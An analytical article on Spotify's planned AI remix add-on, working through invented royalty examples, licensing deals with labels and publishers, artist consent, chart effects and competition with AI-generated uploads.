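A streaming service can pay the original artist for a fan's remix without using AI. In June 2026, Deezer launched Remix Lab, which lets fans rework songs with conventional controls if the artist consents. Every stream of a remix earns royalties, according to Constantin's *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (2026).

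### Does a remix raise the artist's share?

An invented example can test Söderström's claim. Suppose the royalty pool for one month is $1,000,000 and people play 100 million streams, so each stream earns one cent. The real figure is lower, roughly $0.003 to $0.005 according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, but a round number makes the effects easier to see. Adair's 1 million streams earn $10,000, the total Spotify pays for his music before his label, the publishers and Adair divide it.

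Adair now lets fans remix his songs, and people play the results 200,000 times in the month. If all of this is extra listening, Adair's total rises to 1.2 million streams and Spotify's to 100.2 million:

$1,000,000 × (1,200,000 ÷ 100,200,000) = $11,976

Adair earns $1,976 more, and since the pool has not grown, that money comes from everyone else paid from it. Another artist with 1 million streams, who has not agreed to remixes, earns $9,980 instead of $10,000.

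The result changes if people play the remixes instead of Adair's own recordings. In every row below except the first, people play the remixes 200,000 times.

| What happens to other listening | All streams | Adair | Artist who does not take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remixes | 100,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The remix plays are all extra | 100,200,000 | $11,976 | $9,980 |
| 150,000 of them replace plays of Adair's originals | 100,050,000 | $10,495 | $9,995 |
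| All of them replace plays of Adair's originals | 100,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| All are extra, and they lead to 50,000 more plays of the originals | 100,250,000 | $12,469 | $9,975 |

Söderström is therefore right as long as the remixes gain more plays than the originals lose. That is likely for most artists, since few listeners would give up an original entirely. But the gain can be much smaller than the number of remix plays. When 150,000 of the 200,000 remix plays replace plays of Adair's originals, he keeps only a quarter of the benefit.

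The last row assumes that fan-made versions lead people to the originals, as Hellman predicted in May without giving evidence.

The remixes could also replace plays of other people's music. If all 200,000 did, Adair would earn $12,000. The artist who does not take part would earn $9,980, assuming that everyone else lost plays in proportion to their size. That is almost what they would earn if the remixes were extra listening, so it makes little difference to artists who do not take part which of the two happens.

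The example probably overstates what remixes would earn because it leaves out free users, whose plays are paid for only from a separate and much smaller pool of advertising money. A remix played mostly by free users would earn much less than one with the same number of plays by subscribers.

Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams a year for recording royalties could matter even more. If fans made 4,000 remixes of Adair's songs and each was played 50 times, the remixes would get 200,000 plays in total, but none would come near the minimum. If Spotify literally treated each remix like any other song, as Luiga described, Adair's label would earn nothing from them. Spotify could avoid this by adding the remixes' plays to those of the original recording. It reportedly plans to do so for its charts, but has not said whether it would for royalties too.

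### What the add-on fee would change

The fee matters because it is new money, whereas extra plays by existing subscribers only divide the old money differently. How much it helps depends on several things Spotify has not disclosed, so the next calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The $1,000,000 pool is two thirds of what 150,000 Premium subscribers pay at $10 a month each.
- The add-on costs $4.50 a month, the middle of the price range the Financial Times reported.
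- Spotify passes two thirds of the fee to rights holders, or $3 per buyer, and pays for the computing out of its own third.
- Ten artists of Adair's size take part, and each gains 200,000 extra plays. The total is then 102 million streams.

If 1 per cent of the subscribers buy the add-on, rights holders receive an extra $4,500 a month. If 5 per cent buy it, they receive an extra $22,500. Spotify could put this money into the general pool or divide it only among the participating artists.

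| Buyers and division of the fee | Adair | Artist who does not take part |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | $11,765 | $9,804 |
| 1% buy; money goes into the pool | $11,818 | $9,848 |
| 1% buy; participating artists share it equally | $12,215 | $9,804 |
| 5% buy; money goes into the pool | $12,029 | $10,025 |
| 5% buy; participating artists share it equally | $14,015 | $9,804 |

Artists who don't take part in the tool recover their losses only if Spotify puts the fee into the pool and about 4.4 per cent of subscribers pay it. The companies have promised that participants will share in the value of the covers and remixes, which may mean that the fee would go to participants instead. Everyone else would then have a smaller share of the pool and nothing to make up for it.

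Five per cent would be a very good result for Spotify. More than a million people had bought Audiobooks+ by May, about one in 300 Premium subscribers. *Kobalt songwriters gain paid Spotify remix income in publishing side deal*, from the trade site PPC Land, mentions research suggesting that roughly 20 per cent of subscribers would pay extra for enhanced features, but people often say in surveys that they would buy something and then don't. The question was also about better features in general, and plenty of people would pay for better sound without wanting to remix anything.

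If 1 per cent of the 306 million subscribers Cobb reported for the third quarter paid $4.50 a month, rights holders would receive about $110 million a year, again assuming they get two-thirds of the revenue. That would add about 1 per cent to the $10 billion Spotify paid out in 2024. The figure would probably be lower, because Spotify charges less in many countries.

The labels are nevertheless interested in the fee. Days before Spotify's February earnings call, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told analysts that "superfan tiers of the future will all include AI functionality to create", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI derivatives as new revenue stream for artists*. He said Warner was already talking to streaming services about including such tools in more expensive tiers. A label that owns much of the popular music on Spotify gains if people pay more each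 month, but gains little if they only switch from one of its tracks to another.

### Who would share the money

On the February call, Norström said Spotify "will not do deals that aren't good for artists". Whether the remix deals meet that standard depends largely on how the label, performer and songwriters divide the money, which none of the companies has disclosed.

Suppose three quarters of the $1,976 from Adair's extra plays is for the recording and one quarter is for the song. His label then receives $1,482, and Brandt and her publisher receive $494. Adair would get $296 under an old contract that gives him 20 per cent of the label's streaming income, or $741 under a newer one that gives him 50 per cent. He may get nothing for now if the label is still recovering an advance from his royalties.

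Musicians without a traditional label could keep more of the money from fan-made versions, because no record company takes most of the recording income first. Artists who release their own recordings through TuneCore can earn these royalties if they opt in, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026). However, they may have fewer fans to make remixes.

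Songwriters have a good argument for a larger share than they get from an ordinary stream, because a fan-made cover may use all of Brandt's melody and words without any sound from Adair's recording. If Spotify applied its usual split, most of the money would still go to the recording side. The publishers' agreements may set a different split, but their terms are secret.

It is even less clear who earns what when the tool uses a second singer's voice. Suppose a subscriber asks for "The Late Ferry" as Mina Solheim might have sung it. The reported plan sends the royalties to the artists behind the original song, and Solheim wasn't one of them. But the subscriber chose Solheim's voice, and Solheim would have little reason to allow its use without payment.

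Paying Solheim could turn Adair's small gain into a loss. Suppose 150,000 of the 200,000 remix plays replace plays of his originals, every remix uses Solheim's voice, and Solheim's side gets 30 per cent of the royalties. Adair's side would then earn the equivalent of 140,000 plays from the remixes but lose 150,000 plays of the originals. His income would fall to $9,895, less than if he had never taken part. He loses money whenever the share of remix royalties he gives up is larger than the share of remix plays that don't replace plays of his originals.

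Spotify has also not said whether the fan earns anything. In the plan the Financial Times described, the fan pays for the tool and the original artist receives the royalties. That is reasonable for someone who makes a remix for fun, but less so for someone whose version gets a million plays. A professional remixer would normally expect a fee or a share of the income.

Not paying fans has a practical advantage, though. If they earned royalties, some would try to earn more by making versions in bulk and using software to play them.

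### Counting the plays on Spotify's charts

If plays of fan-made versions were credited to the original song, they could raise its chart position without the versions themselves appearing on the chart. For example, if Adair's recording of "The Late Ferry" had 900,000 plays in a week and fan-made versions of it had 150,000, Spotify would count 1,050,000 plays for the song, putting it ahead of one with 1 million plays and no remixes.

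This makes sense if a chart is meant to measure a song's popularity in all its forms, but less sense if people read it as a ranking of recordings. For example, a cover in Solheim's voice might become popular because people like Solheim, but its plays would raise the position of Adair's record.

Spotify would also have to decide which recording to credit when a song has several. Dolly Parton and Whitney Houston each recorded "I Will Always Love You". A dance remix built on Houston's vocal should clearly be credited to Houston's recording, but a fan-made cover that uses no audio from either recording could be credited to either. The simplest rule would be to credit the recording the subscriber started from.

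In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, 60 per cent of streaming users thought fully AI-generated tracks should not be in major charts alongside human-made ones (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). The question was about separate AI tracks, so the result does not show what people would think of a human recording whose chart position partly depends on AI remixes. They might object more if Spotify combined the play counts without showing how many plays came from the original and how many from the remixes.

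Devoted fans already organise to play a favourite artist's songs repeatedly. The tool would let them make new versions to play in the same way, and Spotify might find fake plays harder to detect if people spread them over thousands of remixes. Spotify could limit how many remix plays count, or publish a separate chart for fan-made versions. The reported plan affects only Spotify's own charts, and Billboard in the United States and the Official Charts Company in Britain set their own rules.

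### Would fan-made versions crowd out other music?

According to TechSpot, the composer and artists' rights campaigner Ed Newton-Rex warned that letting fans share their creations could flood Spotify with AI remixes. He argued that the remixes would crowd out other songs and pressure more musicians to take part.

In May, Norström defended the tool much as Hellman had, as a legal alternative to piracy. "We want to be the one that's legal and the one that's controlled," he said, according to Hot Press' *Spotify CEO defends move to AI music* (2026). Fan-made versions would differ from ordinary AI spam mainly because they would earn money for a real singer and songwriter who had agreed to them, rather than for an anonymous uploader.

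That answers the complaint that AI music takes money from artists in general, but it does little for an artist who has not agreed to remixes. In the first example, such an artist lost only $20 because only Adair took part, but the loss grows as more artists join. The figures below assume that remixes give every participating artist a fifth more plays and that the pool stays at $1,000,000.

| Who takes part | Participating artist | Artist who does not take part |
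|---|---|---|
| Adair alone | $11,976 | $9,980 |
| Artists with half of all plays | $10,909 | $9,091 |
| Everyone | $10,000 | — |

This is the pressure Newton-Rex described. Each artist earns more by joining than by staying out, whatever the others do. But if all of them join, they earn what they did before Spotify introduced remixes, plus any share of the add-on fee. An artist who dislikes AI remixes could allow them just to avoid losing money.

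Remixes would probably bring each participating artist much less than a gain of a fifth. If the gain were 2 per cent and the participating artists had half of all plays, an artist who stayed out would earn $9,901, about 1 per cent less than before. Most artists would hardly notice the difference in their royalties, but it would add up to a good deal of money across the whole pool.

The sheer number of tracks can also cause crowding out. If 1 per cent of Premium subscribers each made and shared two versions a month, they would add about 200,000 tracks a day. By comparison, Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and such tracks make up more than half of all deliveries on its busiest days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

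Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 per cent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to this music makes up less than half a per cent of all streams on the service. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from its royalty payments.

These figures suggest that even a huge number of fan-made versions might take little listening away from other music. But they are an imperfect guide, because most AI uploads are unfamiliar songs by unknown artists, while a fan-made version starts with a song people already know and may use a famous voice. Fully AI-generated tracks also have a small audience partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations, in part to avoid diluting the royalty pool.

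AI tracks can reach ordinary listeners. Nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In Deezer's survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a large collection is not much, but the difference between these figures suggests that people often fail to recognise AI music. The survey also found that 80 per cent wanted labels on AI music, including tracks that only partly use AI. Spotify has not said how it will label fan-made versions in playlists.

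Fraud should be less of a problem with fan-made versions than with ordinary AI uploads, because an outsider would have no royalties to collect. An artist's own team could still pay for fake plays, as it can with any recording.

Other services have been stricter about AI uploads. On 29 June 2026, Tidal began labelling wholly AI-generated tracks and stopped paying royalties on them, but still accepted them if they met its standards (Music Business Worldwide, *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*). On 24 November, it announced that it would ban them completely from 9 December. Its head of music, Robert Andersen, said that labelling the tracks and withholding royalties had not been enough.

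Tidal found that 43 per cent of the tracks it received in the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated. On 6 November the figure was over 60 per cent. The company will delete about 29 million tracks by the new year. Andersen said that 96 per cent of all AI-generated songs receive no plays. Tidal has also removed more than 65,000 tracks it suspected of impersonating artists. Giella (2026) reports these figures in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* and notes that Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI music in January.

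If 96 per cent of the tracks have no listeners, deleting them will free up very little royalty money. A ban mainly improves search results and reduces storage, impersonation and the cost of checking large numbers of new tracks.

Tidal will still accept music that people make with some help from AI. An AI remix that kept Adair's recorded vocal might qualify, but a cover with a wholly synthetic performance in Solheim's voice probably would not, even if everyone involved had agreed to it, because Tidal's rule depends on how much of a track is AI-generated. Spotify's plan instead depends on whether the artists and songwriters gave permission.

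Spotify also removes AI music, though for different reasons. According to Giella, it announced in October that it had taken down 75 million AI tracks and kept more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations. It could also keep fan-made versions out of recommendations to limit how much they crowd out other music. Listeners could still find them through search, the original song's page or a friend's playlist, but Spotify would not play them automatically to people who had never asked for one. Spotify has so far said that fan-made versions will be discoverable, but not whether it will recommend them.

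## Signing up labels and artists, August to December 2026

Until August 2026, only Universal had announced a licence for the covers and remixes tool. Spotify then signed three more partners in eleven weeks, adding many independent labels, a large independent publisher and musicians who release their own records. In November, Luiga suggested that too few artists had agreed to take part.

### Merlin, Kobalt and Believe

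Merlin signed up on 4 August. According to Spotify's announcement, it negotiates with streaming services for independent labels and distributors in more than 70 countries, and these members together have 15 per cent of the recorded music market. They include Sub Pop, Warp, Domino and Epitaph. Members can license their music under the terms Merlin agrees. The network contains about 30,000 labels, whose artists can choose whether to make their music available. Merlin's chief executive, Charlie Lexton, said Spotify's respect for artists' rights had made the decision "an easy one".

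This licence covers recordings but not the songs on them, which may belong to the band, a small publisher or a large one. A band on Sub Pop could therefore agree to remixes while its songs remain unlicensed.

The publisher Kobalt signed nine days later. It handles more than 1 million songs but sold its recorded-music business, AWAL, to Sony in 2021, so its licence covers only song rights. The deal was Spotify's first for the tool with a publisher outside Universal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal and Merlin deals, Spotify inks agreement with Kobalt* (2026). Hellman said publishers and songwriters were essential partners because "covers and remixes begin with the song".

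Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, said Spotify had built its new tools on "ethical training, fair compensation, and intentional guardrails". Spotify has said less about how it trained the remix generator. Hubert may have seen terms that the public has not, but he did not say what made the training ethical or what the guardrails would prevent.

The French distributor Believe joined on 20 October, along with its subsidiary TuneCore, which musicians without a label use to put their recordings on streaming services. The tool is for covers and remixes, not wholly new works, according to Believe's announcement, as summarised in *Believe klinkt sich bei KI-Remixen von Spotify ein* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). Each remix will link to the original track and artist.

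Believe's founder, Denis Ladegaillerie, said the agreement would encourage fans to make remixes within Spotify's controlled platform. This is the clearest public sign so far that Spotify plans a closed platform, though he did not say that subscribers would be unable to download their versions.

| Announced | Partner | Rights | Who can choose to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Universal | Recordings and songs | Artists and songwriters |
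| 4 August | Merlin | Recordings | Artists on labels under Merlin's Spotify agreement |
| 13 August | Kobalt | Songs | Songwriters |
| 20 October | Believe and TuneCore | Recordings | Artists and labels |

Söderström said in August that "virtually every rights holder who wants can join in". His claim was better supported for recordings than for songs, because a songwriter whose publisher was neither Universal nor Kobalt had no announced way to take part, even if the singer's label had signed.

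In November 2025, Spotify announced that it and the National Music Publishers' Association, an American trade body, had opened an online portal where independent publishers could accept a direct licence for music in videos. A similar portal for remixes could bring in many small publishers without separate negotiations, but Spotify has not announced one.

### Sony, Warner and the Beatles precedent

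Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October, according to Music Business Worldwide, citing the Financial Times. Neither label had announced a licence for the tool by late November. Six months earlier, MBI Deep Dives had predicted that the other labels would probably follow Universal soon.

Sony and Warner both joined Spotify's October 2025 statement on AI products, so they have not rejected the idea. The reports give no reason for the delay in either negotiation, so it is unclear whether Warner, which has licensed Suno and Udio, will be easier to sign than Sony, which is still suing both.

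On the August earnings call, an analyst asked Söderström whether Spotify needed licences from every major label before launch. He replied, "we do not need a deal with all the majors". According to Music Business Worldwide, he pointed out that Spotify had started without significant parts of the catalogue and that the Beatles and Metallica took years to arrive. Spotify wanted as many artists as possible but did not expect to have them all.

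Spotify's own history shows that people will use a music service with some famous names missing. But Spotify had licences from all the major labels when it launched in 2008, and most of the notable gaps were individual acts. A tool without Sony and Warner would lack the recordings of two of the three largest record companies.

Sony and Warner also have publishing companies that own shares of songs Universal's artists recorded. Spotify could launch without any Sony or Warner recordings and still need those publishers' permission to use many of Universal's hits. Söderström's answer is therefore right about launching the service, but it understates how much of Universal's own catalogue could depend on its competitors.

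### Why a label's licence is not an artist's consent

American copyright law usually lets a label license a recording without asking the singer. Under Spotify's opt-in rule, however, artists will decide for themselves whether to take part, even if their label has already licensed its catalogue for the tool, according to the Financial Times.

Spotify can offer a recording only if the label has licensed it and the singer has agreed. A singer can therefore refuse even when Universal has licensed the recording. Spotify cannot offer recordings from Sony labels, even if the singers agree, because Sony has not licensed them. Merlin's agreement also requires both, so an artist's consent is not enough if the label is not part of the agreement.

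The value of the opt-in depends partly on what form an artist's consent must take, which the companies have not said. Consent might require a new signature, or a label might be able to rely on a general clause about new technology in an existing contract. A label could also ask for consent in a new recording contract, when an unknown musician has little power to refuse.

Spotify and Universal have been meeting individual artists to bring their music into the tool. Universal earns money if they agree, and it decides how much to spend on promoting their next records. A singer waiting for the label to schedule a first album may therefore find it harder to decline than a star with a good lawyer, even if nobody threatens anything.

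Songwriters have to be persuaded too. RouteNote, citing the trade publication Music Ally, reported that Hubert said they were "generally inclined [to opt in] but with strings attached", while some saw AI as a threat to their craft. Hubert's comment suggests that many will want to know the terms before agreeing, and that a simple yes-or-no choice may not be enough.

Money is probably among those terms. Songs typically earn about a quarter of streaming royalties and recordings the rest. But in June the National Music Publishers' Association announced an agreement with Udio. The association's president, David Israelite, said it was the first to "value songs and sound recordings equally". Songwriters therefore have good reason to ask Spotify for something similar.

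### One song with three writers

Take another invented song, "Kitchen Radio". Dina Castell recorded it for a Universal label but did not write it. Its three writers have different publishers:

| Person | Part in the song | Company | Has the company licensed the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina Castell | Singer | Universal's record label | Yes |
| Owen Pryce | Writer, 50% | Universal's publishing company | Yes |
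| Freya Lund | Writer, 30% | Kobalt | Yes |
| Sam Okoro | Writer, 20% | Sony's publishing company | No |

A subscriber wants to turn "Kitchen Radio" into a reggae track. If Spotify requires every share of the song to be licensed and every contributor to agree, all four people and all four companies must approve. Three of the companies have signed, but Sony's publishing company has not licensed Okoro's fifth of the song. Under that rule, the song would stay out of the tool even if Okoro agreed.

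If Sony signs and Castell, Pryce and Okoro agree, Lund could still block the song by refusing. Participation in the Universal agreement requires consent from both the artist and the songwriters, which most naturally means all the songwriters. But Spotify has not confirmed that every songwriter must agree, and its announcement with Kobalt does not explain how the tool will handle songs whose writers have different publishers.

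Lund might not have a legal veto. In the United States, one co-writer can normally license a whole song on non-exclusive terms and share the proceeds with the others, unless they have agreed otherwise. Pryce's publisher might therefore be able to license the reggae version without Lund's consent. But publishers usually license only their own shares, and British law requires all co-owners to agree. Spotify could not easily rely on the American rule in its other markets.

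Spotify could also try to use the compulsory licence for Lund's share of a cover that keeps the basic melody. Even if that licence applies to AI covers, using it after a writer had refused would break Spotify's promise to get consent.

Kobalt's agreement with ElevenLabs is stricter about shared songs. It covers only songs for which Kobalt controls all the mechanical rights (the rights to reproduce the song), so "Kitchen Radio" would not qualify even if its writers wanted it included. That rule is practical for a company that needs training material and can use other songs instead, but it would seriously limit Spotify, whose subscribers will ask for particular songs.

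Because a song can need several people's consent, the share of usable songs can also be much smaller than the share of people who are willing. The figures below are illustrative and assume that everyone involved in a song must agree and that each person decides independently.

| Chance that each person agrees | Singer who wrote the song alone | Singer and three writers | Singer and five writers |
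|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 2% |

The real figures would probably be higher, because people who work together often share opinions and a keen singer can persuade a co-writer. The pattern still matters for pop hits, which often have many writers. Even if four out of five people in the business said yes, Spotify could lose more than half of the songs made by a singer and three writers.

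A musician who writes and records alone is the easiest to license, since one person can give permission for both the song and the recording. Many independent artists work this way.

### Opting in through Believe or TuneCore

Believe and TuneCore have explained their opt-in process in more detail than Spotify's other partners have. Artists and labels first decide whether to be considered for AI-related programmes. Those who agree will then receive information about the Spotify partnership and decide separately whether to join it. Hypebot stressed that agreeing to the first step does not enrol anyone in the remix tool.

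The first step appears to use TuneCore's AI & Data Protection Program, which began in 2024 and has offered artists agreements with Udio and ElevenLabs. Under rules TuneCore published before the Spotify agreement, artists who join may have their music included in licensed training for models that produce general music and do not aim to reproduce their voice or style. For uses the public could associate with an artist, such as remixes or voice imitations, the artist must receive separate information and a chance to review the details.

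A musician may want fans to make remixes but not want their recordings to train other companies' models. If Spotify's offer is open only to members of the programme, that musician may have to accept possible training to receive it. TuneCore lists Udio as a separate choice, which artists can leave while staying in the programme. It lists ElevenLabs, which uses recordings for training, only as part of the programme as a whole. However, TuneCore also tells artists they can opt out of selected opportunities at any time.

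TuneCore's general rules are also less strict than the word "opt-in" suggests. When a new use could be associated with an artist, TuneCore allows 20 days for review before it shares any music with the partner. It calls this period an "opt-out window", so an artist who misses the email could apparently be included by default. The October announcement instead describes a separate decision about Spotify. Spotify's tool will require stronger consent than TuneCore's usual procedure if artists must actively agree, but if silence counts as agreement, opting in will differ little from opting out for artists who rarely check their messages.

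An artist who agrees may still not appear in the tool, because TuneCore's rules let partners select music by genre, language, creative needs and licensing requirements.

#### Setting limits and withdrawing

The partners have not published a list of the limits artists can set in Spotify's tool. Believe names control as one of its four principles for AI, with consent, compensation and transparency, but does not specify which kinds of remix an artist could forbid. Hypebot noted that the controls and the financial terms will determine how useful the tool is to independent musicians.

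TuneCore artists can leave the programme or a particular opportunity at any time. TuneCore will then tell the AI partner to stop future uses of the artist's music "where applicable". On Spotify, this would presumably stop subscribers from making new versions, but it would not by itself remove existing versions, stop other people from playing them or undo any training.

Spotify has not said what it will do with existing remixes when an artist withdraws, and Universal, Merlin and Kobalt have not published withdrawal terms. If an independent singer allowed remixes in March and left in June, after fans had made 500 of them, deleting the remixes would take away the work of people who paid for the tool and leave gaps in other listeners' playlists. Keeping them would leave the singer with versions they no longer want. Spotify could reduce the harm to both sides by letting existing versions remain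 private but removing them from search.

### The reported launch date and price

On 30 October, the Financial Times reported that the tool was expected to launch in the first quarter of 2027 and might be unveiled around the Grammy Awards on 7 February. One person familiar with the plans said Spotify was considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of a normal subscription. The newspaper's sources cautioned that Spotify had not settled the timing or the price.

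Spotify could unveil the tool to the music industry during Grammy week and open it to subscribers in March, still within the first quarter. Grammy week would be a sensible time because many of the artists and managers Spotify needs to persuade will be in one place, but it would be awkward if few of the nominees had signed up.

The reported price is below the top price of $5.99 reported for "Music Pro", but it would cover only the remix tool. At $4.50 a month, a subscriber would pay $54 a year. People may pay that for a tool they use every week, but probably not for one that lacks their favourite singer. The price Spotify can charge depends partly on who agrees to take part.

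Spotify has not confirmed the schedule. In August, Söderström said only that the company would launch the tool "when it's ready" and that the tool would take time to produce significant revenue. By early December, an announcement at the Grammys was about nine weeks away.

### Persuading the artists

A single unnamed source told the Financial Times that current stars have been harder to sign than some veteran acts. The newspaper's report does not name any artist who has accepted or refused, but the claim is consistent with the two groups' different positions.

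An older act may have a large catalogue that few young people play, and fan-made versions could lead some of them to the originals. Söderström has aimed his sales pitch at such artists. A current star already has young listeners, earns money from concerts and merchandise, and usually plans each release carefully. A thousand unofficial-sounding versions could distract from a new single, and a modest increase in royalties may not be worth an argument with fans who dislike AI.

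Stars' public statements about AI can be misleading evidence of whether they will sign up. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, told The Hollywood Reporter in October, "I would never use AI in any of my music", and called this a "hard line". She was talking about making her own records, not about Spotify's tool. An artist could refuse to use AI in the studio and still let fans experiment with finished songs. But an artist who feels strongly about this may not want to sell the technology to fans either, so Universal probably can't assume that its stars will treat the two questions separately.

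Spotify's executives have argued that the tool should appeal even to artists who are suspicious of AI. Söderström said in August that many people were sceptical of entirely new artificial music, but that Spotify was doing something different, "and artists see that". He also said ordinary generative music would happen with or without Spotify, while this product "needs to exist so that existing artists can participate". The argument gives artists a reason to prefer licensed remixes to earning nothing from AI, but it is less persuasive to those who object to both AI remixes and generative music.

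Luiga sounded more cautious at the Morgan Stanley conference in November. According to Schwarzkopp, Luiga said that launching with too few artists would make no sense because the product would not be good and would lack sufficient reach. Universal was working to persuade its artists, but the idea was new to them, and Luiga said that artists think differently from people in finance. Asked how many had agreed, Luiga said that was for the labels to answer.

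These comments are consistent with Söderström's view that Spotify can launch without every artist, but they show that it needs some minimum level of participation, which it has probably not reached. Neither executive has said what that minimum is. The number of artists would be a poor measure of it, because listening is so concentrated that one superstar could be worth more to the product than thousands of little-known musicians.

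Counting licences can overstate Spotify's progress because a licence adds only the music of artists who agree to take part. Merlin's members have 15 per cent of the recorded music market, but if the artists who agree account for only a fifth of the listening to those members' music, the licence adds 3 per cent of the market to the tool. The missing songwriters could reduce that share further.

Spotify also wants many artists to agree before the tool launches, but they may first want to hear what it does to their songs and see how much it pays. A small preview with a few willing acts could provide examples, but it would show little about how much artists would earn. Stars may follow if veteran artists join first and do well, but they will be harder to recruit if the first popular remixes are embarrassing.

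### Could opting in become a necessity?

Joe Foley argued in Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music* that taking part may not stay voluntary in practice. If enough artists join, and remixable songs attract more activity and appear in more playlists, other songs could become harder to find, and joining could become "an economic necessity". Foley also described users' and musicians' reaction to the plan as tepid.

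Foley's concern is exposure, which is separate from the royalties lost when remixes increase the total number of streams. A fan turns a song into a dance track and shares it, and some of the people who hear it follow the link to the original. The original gains plays and saves, which recommendation systems commonly treat as signs that other people would like it too. More recommendations bring more listeners, some of whom make remixes. A comparable song whose writer declined gets none of this help.

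The reported plan to credit remix plays to the original on Spotify's charts would strengthen the effect, because a higher chart position is itself publicity. Spotify would only have to keep rewarding activity as it does now, without penalising anyone for refusing.

The companies answer that participation is a choice. In the announcements with Merlin and Kobalt, Hellman also repeated his claim that fan-made versions send listeners back to the originals.

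Hellman's point is a good reason for an artist to join, but it also strengthens Foley's objection. If fan-made versions send many listeners to the originals, artists who refuse will miss out on those listeners. If they send very few, artists will lose little by refusing, but the tool will also do less for those who accept. Spotify therefore cannot promise participants a large promotional benefit and also assure other artists that they will lose nothing by staying out.

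This pressure would probably be small at first, because only people who pay for the add-on can make remixes and most songs will attract few remixes. It could be greater in dance music or on viral playlists, where new versions already help songs spread. An artist with devoted listeners who play whole albums might hardly notice it.

Spotify has already shown with Discovery Mode, introduced in 2020, that a voluntary programme can put pressure on musicians. Artists and labels can accept a lower royalty on some plays in return for a better chance of being recommended. Critics objected that if most musicians accepted, they would all earn less and nobody would gain an advantage. Musicians who take part in the remix tool should earn more, not less, but there is a similar worry about what happens to those who decline.

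Spotify could reduce the pressure by ignoring remix activity when it recommends original songs. It could also publish how often it recommends songs that allow remixes compared with similar songs that don't. The companies' promises of consent, credit and compensation include neither measure.
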